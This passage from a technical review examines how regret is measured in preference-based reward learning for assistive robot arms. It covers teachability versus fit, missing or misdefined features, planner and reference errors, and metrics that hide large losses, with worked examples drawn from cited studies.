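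In *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024), participants taught their own preferences for how a robot arm handed them objects and how a small robot expressed emotions through gestures. They ranked three behaviours at a time, and the researchers compared the learning methods by how participants perceived them. Pilot participants had asked for a way to refer back to earlier behaviours, so the interface included a box for this. A saved favourite could also be used as a test at the end. If a person prefers it to the robot's final motion, the final motion has some regret, though its exact size is unknown.

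### Teachability and fit

Assigning participants an objective tests teachability, meaning whether people can communicate a known preference to the robot. The test is demanding because the participant has to understand the objective, recognise where the robot departs from it and give feedback that the robot interprets correctly. Low regret is good evidence that all three steps worked.

A study that assigns preferences doesn't test whether the robot's motion fits the participant's own wishes. Someone in the study by Losey and colleagues might have liked the cup to stay high above the table but would still have pushed it down because that was the assignment. People teaching their own preferences may have to watch the robot to discover what they want, and they may change their minds. But they don't have to remember someone else's priorities, so some people might teach their own preferences more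 accurately than assigned ones.

The results from Merker and colleagues show why treating teachability as a measure of satisfaction is risky. To improve questions about features that earlier teaching had covered poorly, they tested correcting the robot's initial belief and telling participants which feature to focus on. Each change significantly increased the true reward of the motions the robot ranked highest, and the two worked best together. But when participants ranked the four combinations, the differences weren't significant. The two versions that told participants which feature to focus on had average ranks of 2.08 and 2.17, where 1 is best, while the corrected belief alone came last at 3.00.

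The study had only 12 participants, so this result doesn't show that they had no preference. The rankings may also reflect how pleasant the questions were to answer more than what the robot learned, because explanations reduced the workload and the corrected belief didn't. Some participants liked being told where to focus, but one preferred to balance the features personally.

A study can test both properties with the same people. They could first teach the robot an assigned objective, which gives an exact regret for each method. They could then teach it their own preferences and choose between the final motions without knowing which method produced them. A method that does better only in the first part is easier to teach, but has not been shown to produce motions people prefer.

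## What does regret miss when the features or the planner are wrong?

To calculate regret, an experimenter needs a list of features that covers what the person cares about and a planner that finds the best trajectory. If the experimenter assigns the person an objective, the list covers it because the experimenter built the objective from that list. A person's own preferences may include something that isn't on the list, and planners for real robot arms often return a good trajectory rather than the best one.

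### When a feature is missing

In the three-trajectory task, the person's weights are (0.5, 0.5) and B is ideal. Suppose the designer left out the second feature. The robot and the experimenter who calculates its regret then both score motions on the first feature alone.

| Trajectory | Features | Score on the first feature only | Measured regret | Score on both features | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
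| A | (1.0, 0.2) | **0.50** | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.35 | 0.15 | **0.70** | 0 |
| C | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The robot follows A and has a measured regret of zero, but the person loses 0.1 and may well object. Further teaching won't help, because the planner returns A when the weight on the first feature is positive and C when it is negative. A robot that carried out B would please the person but have a measured regret of 0.15, so an experimenter going by measured regret would pick the wrong robot.

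The person's true loss has an upper limit:

true regret ≤ measured regret + |hidden weight| × range of the hidden feature

The ideal trajectory can't outscore the robot's on the known features by more than the measured regret, so any further loss must come from the hidden feature. In the example, the total loss is at most 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. But nobody can calculate the second term for a feature they haven't thought of.

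A robot can also satisfy a preference by accident when it lacks the feature for it. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), 12 people guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee while keeping it away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from the person's body. From one starting position, some of the demonstrations also stayed well clear of a laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about avoiding the laptop. As long as the person and the laptop stay where they are, avoiding one will often mean avoiding the other, so regret may be low even if the experimenter includes the missing feature when calculating it. Regret could rise sharply if the person moves to another chair.

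A feature can also be included but defined wrongly. The same researchers measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it at every point on the path. By that definition, the best motion drops the cup to the table immediately and then moves it along just above the surface. Most participants lowered it gradually instead. Suppose the cup starts 0.5 metres up and the path has 11 evenly spaced points. The distances add up to 0.5 if the cup drops at once and to 2.75 if it descends steadily, so with a weight of −1, the participant's own demonstration has a regret of 2.25. Some of that regret could come from clumsiness, but the researchers describe the gradual descent as smoother and more natural. If they are right, most participants didn't want the trajectory that the regret calculation treats as ideal.

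### Noticing that something is missing

A robot can sometimes tell from a person's pushes that its list is incomplete. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, compare each push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person could have achieved that change with far less effort, they probably wanted something else. The robot's confidence that it understands the push is

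confidence = k / [2 × (‖push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²)]

where k is the number of dimensions in the robot's actions. With k = 7 and a push whose squared size is 10, confidence is 3.5 if the smallest push has a squared size of 9, but only 0.39 if it has a squared size of 1. When confidence is low, the robot barely changes its weights.

*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case. A simulated arm had learned features for staying away from a laptop and a vase. After the laptop was moved, the arm's path passed close to it, so a person pushed the arm away. But the laptop feature was still tied to the old position, so the original and corrected paths both had features of (0, 0). The smallest push that produces those features is no push at all, so the arm had low confidence that its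 features explained the correction. Regret computed from these features would be the same for both paths, whatever the weights.

Lourenço and colleagues then recalculated the features as if both paths had shifted along with the laptop. The push now lowered the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6, so the robot could infer that it had the right feature in the wrong place. If no shifted feature explains a push, the robot asks the person to teach it a new one. But low confidence can also come from a wrong assumption about how people give corrections, and Lourenço and colleagues leave open how to tell that from a missing feature.

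In the 2018 study, 12 people corrected two robots, a cautious one that used this check and one that learned from every push. The cautious robot had lower regret when people corrected a feature that wasn't on its list (p = 0.001), but there was no significant difference when the feature was on the list. Bobu and colleagues measured regret as the unweighted absolute difference in features between the ideal motion and the actual one, and they don't specify whether this included the missing feature. Neither robot could learn that feature, so the advantage probably came from doing less damage to the others. The ratings fit this explanation. Participants reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but they didn't rate it significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding how they wanted it done.

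### Testing newly taught features

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) lets the person teach the missing feature directly. The person leads the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as right above the laptop, to a place where it is weak. From several of these traces, a neural network learns a feature whose value falls along each trace, and the robot adds that feature to its list.

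The researchers chose the true reward themselves. It gave a weight of 0 to the angle of the cup, 10 to a feature the robot already knew about and 10 to one it didn't. The missing feature was distance from the laptop, the table or a person, depending on the task. The researchers hid it from the robot but included it in the evaluation, so their results reflect the loss caused by the missing feature.

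To judge behaviour, they planned motions for 100 random pairs of start and goal, and divided each motion's true score by the score of the motion planned with the true reward. All the scores are negative, so a ratio of 1 is ideal and higher ratios are worse. Subtracting 1 from this ratio gives the path error used elsewhere in this field. The comparison method learned a neural reward from ten full demonstrations, and the new method used ten traces.

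The traces significantly improved the motions (F(1, 596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001) and improved the accuracy of the reward far more clearly (F(1, 595) = 335.5). By a standard conversion of these F values, the choice of method accounts for about 36% of the remaining variation in reward error but only 2.5% of the variation in the behaviour ratio. The difference may be partly because some pairs of start and goal are much harder than others. Errors in the reward also don't affect the arm's motion if they are in places where the arm would never go.

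An expert supplied the traces for that comparison. In a separate study, 12 people with technical backgrounds used a mouse to teach features in a simulator. Their features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones, and the rewards built on them were more accurate than those learned from demonstrations. But the researchers didn't plan motions with these rewards, so the study doesn't show how much regret would result.

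*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to a robot that starts with no features and has to learn one, two or three. When experts taught the features, the robot's motions were not significantly better than the comparison method's across all three tasks. The researchers found an advantage when they left out the one-feature task, with F(1, 397) = 5.75 and a reported p-value of 0.0097, but that F value corresponds to a p-value of about 0.017. When novices taught the features, the learned reward had no reliable advantage, though this comparison favored the other method, which had expert demonstrations from the physical robot.

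Participants in both papers taught only features that the researchers had described to them. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test features people know only implicitly, and that people may not know how to teach an abstract feature such as comfort. Other studies also tend to use simple features. In one study, Losey and colleagues chose path length, height above the table and the angle of the cup so that participants would know intuitively how to correct them. Low regret on features like these is weak evidence that a method would work for comfort.

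*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) lets the person move the objects instead of the arm. If a cup stands next to a laptop, pushing the arm away from both doesn't show which one mattered, but moving the laptop while the arm repeats the same motion does. In their tests, no model could identify the laptop from arm movements alone, while one of their models learned roughly the right feature from the edits.

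Ngui and colleagues compared the learned feature with the true one, using mean squared error, rank correlation and a measure of how well the learned feature picked out the areas to avoid. They didn't plan any motions, and they made all the traces themselves. Two of their models learned to avoid too wide an area around the laptop. This might cause no regret on an empty table, but on a crowded one the arm could take a long detour around a place the person doesn't mind.

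### Separating learning errors from planning errors

Even with the right features and weights, a robot can move badly because its planner misses the best path. Many planners start with a rough path and improve it in small steps until no small change helps. They can get stuck in a local optimum, such as the best route to the left of an obstacle when the best route overall is on the right.

We can separate the two sources of regret if we know the exact optimum for the estimated weights:

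learning loss = θ* · Φ(ideal) − θ* · Φ(exact optimum for θ̂)

planning loss = θ* · Φ(exact optimum for θ̂) − θ* · Φ(executed trajectory)

The learning loss and the planning loss are both measured with the true weights, and they add up to regret. The learning loss can't be negative, because no trajectory scores higher than the ideal one under those weights. The planning loss can be negative, because the planner optimizes for θ̂, and a motion that scores below the best possible under θ̂ may suit the person better.

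There is a third possible error. Experimenters usually need a planner to find the ideal trajectory too, and it can get stuck there as well. If we call the resulting shortfall the reference error, then

measured regret = learning loss + planning loss − reference error

The table applies this to the three-trajectory task, with both features back on the list and true weights of (0.5, 0.5).

| Estimated weights | Exact optimum for them | Executed | Supposed ideal | Learning loss | Planning loss | Reference error | Measured regret |
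|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | B | A | B | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | A | B | B | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | B | B | A | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| (0.7, 0.3) | A | A | A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the first row, the robot has learned the weights perfectly and all the regret comes from the planner, so more teaching would not reduce it. In the second row, the planner fails to find the best motion under the learned weights and happens to return the one the person wants, which hides the learning error. If an engineer later installed a better planner, regret would rise from 0 to 0.1.

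The third row has negative regret because the supposed ideal is worse than what the robot did. The second maze in the EPIC tests, described earlier, is a similar case. A negative result proves that the reference is wrong, and the same fault may be making other results too low without pushing them below zero. Using the robot's trajectory as the new reference and recalculating every regret that relied on the old one is better than rounding the negative result up to zero.

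In the last row, the planner correctly returns A for the estimated weights, but it also gets stuck on A when the experimenter uses it to find the ideal. The measured regret is therefore zero, although the person loses 0.1.

Some of these errors are easy to detect by scoring each trajectory under the weights used to plan the other. In the first row, B scores 0.70 under the robot's estimate and the executed trajectory scores 0.60, so the planner must have failed. In the third row, the negative regret already indicates an error. The check can't detect anything in the second and fourth rows because the executed trajectory and the supposed ideal are the same.

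For those cases we need other candidate paths. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith compared each path from their optimiser with a set of precomputed paths and kept whichever scored best under the same weights. This check would expose the planner's failure in the second row if the set included A, and would correct the reference in the fourth row if it included B.

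The repair takes little computation, since scoring a stored path requires only multiplying its features by the weights. The chosen path is then at least as good as every other path in the table, but there may be a better one that nobody sampled. Regret can still be negative if the optimiser finds a path for the robot's weights that suits the person better than any path found for the person's own weights. Adding the robot's path to the table before choosing the person's ideal path prevents this, but it also removes a sign that the optimiser missed a better path.

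The repair also changes what the experiment measures, so a robot deployed with the optimiser but not the table may have a different regret from the published figure. None of this affects Mobile, the third task in that paper. Its planner always finds the optimal path, so all the regret there is learning loss.

### What one number leaves out

Even when the features and the planner are both right, a weighted sum can let a gain in one feature make up for a dangerous loss in another. For example, a person might give path length and closeness a weight of −1 each. The ideal path has length 1.0 and closeness 0, so it scores −1.00. The robot takes a shortcut past the person's face, with length 0.3 and closeness 0.75, and scores −1.05. Its regret is only 0.05 because the 0.7 reduction in length nearly offsets the 0.75 increase in closeness.

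If the weights describe the person accurately, this is the right answer, since the person would hardly mind the exchange. But many people would accept a slightly closer pass to save time and still refuse a near collision, however much time it saved. With fixed weights, each unit of closeness adds the same penalty, however close the arm already is.

Reporting the difference in each feature would show that the shorter path offset the near collision. The unweighted measure in the 2018 study by Bobu and colleagues also prevents this offsetting, because it uses absolute differences. But it counts the shorter path as an error, just like the near collision, even though the person likes short paths.

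A hard constraint is more reliable for safety. The designer could rule out every path with a closeness above 0.5 and define the ideal as the best path that remains. Violations then need to be counted separately, because a robot that breaks the rule can have negative regret. For example, a forbidden path with features (0.2, 0.7) would score −0.90, which is 0.10 better than the best permitted path. Someone also has to choose the limit, and Bobu and colleagues expect people to find constraints cumbersome to teach with feature traces.

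Two motions can also have identical features but look quite different to the person, because many features are sums or averages over the whole path. If closeness is summed over ten points, an arm that stays at 0.1 throughout has the same total as one that stays at 0 for nine points and reaches 1.0 at the last, so no set of weights can distinguish them. Zero regret for both is correct if the person doesn't care about the difference. Otherwise, the list lacks a feature for the closest approach. The simpler driving task used by Wilde, Kulić and Smith averages the distance to the other car over the path, and their extended version adds the smallest distance. One way to find out whether such a feature is needed is to show people pairs of motions that the robot scores equally.

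Finally, an average over many runs can hide a few very large losses, and a median can hide them completely. In Mobile, the entropy approach had a median path error of zero but a mean of about 0.15. At least half the runs lost nothing, so the others must have averaged at least 0.30, or 30% above the ideal cost. For the regret approach, a few outliers kept the mean at about 0.05 after five questions. If 190 of its 200 runs were perfect, the other ten would have averaged twice the ideal cost. A study can reveal such losses by reporting the largest loss and the share of runs above some tolerable limit, in addition to searching for the worst task instance.
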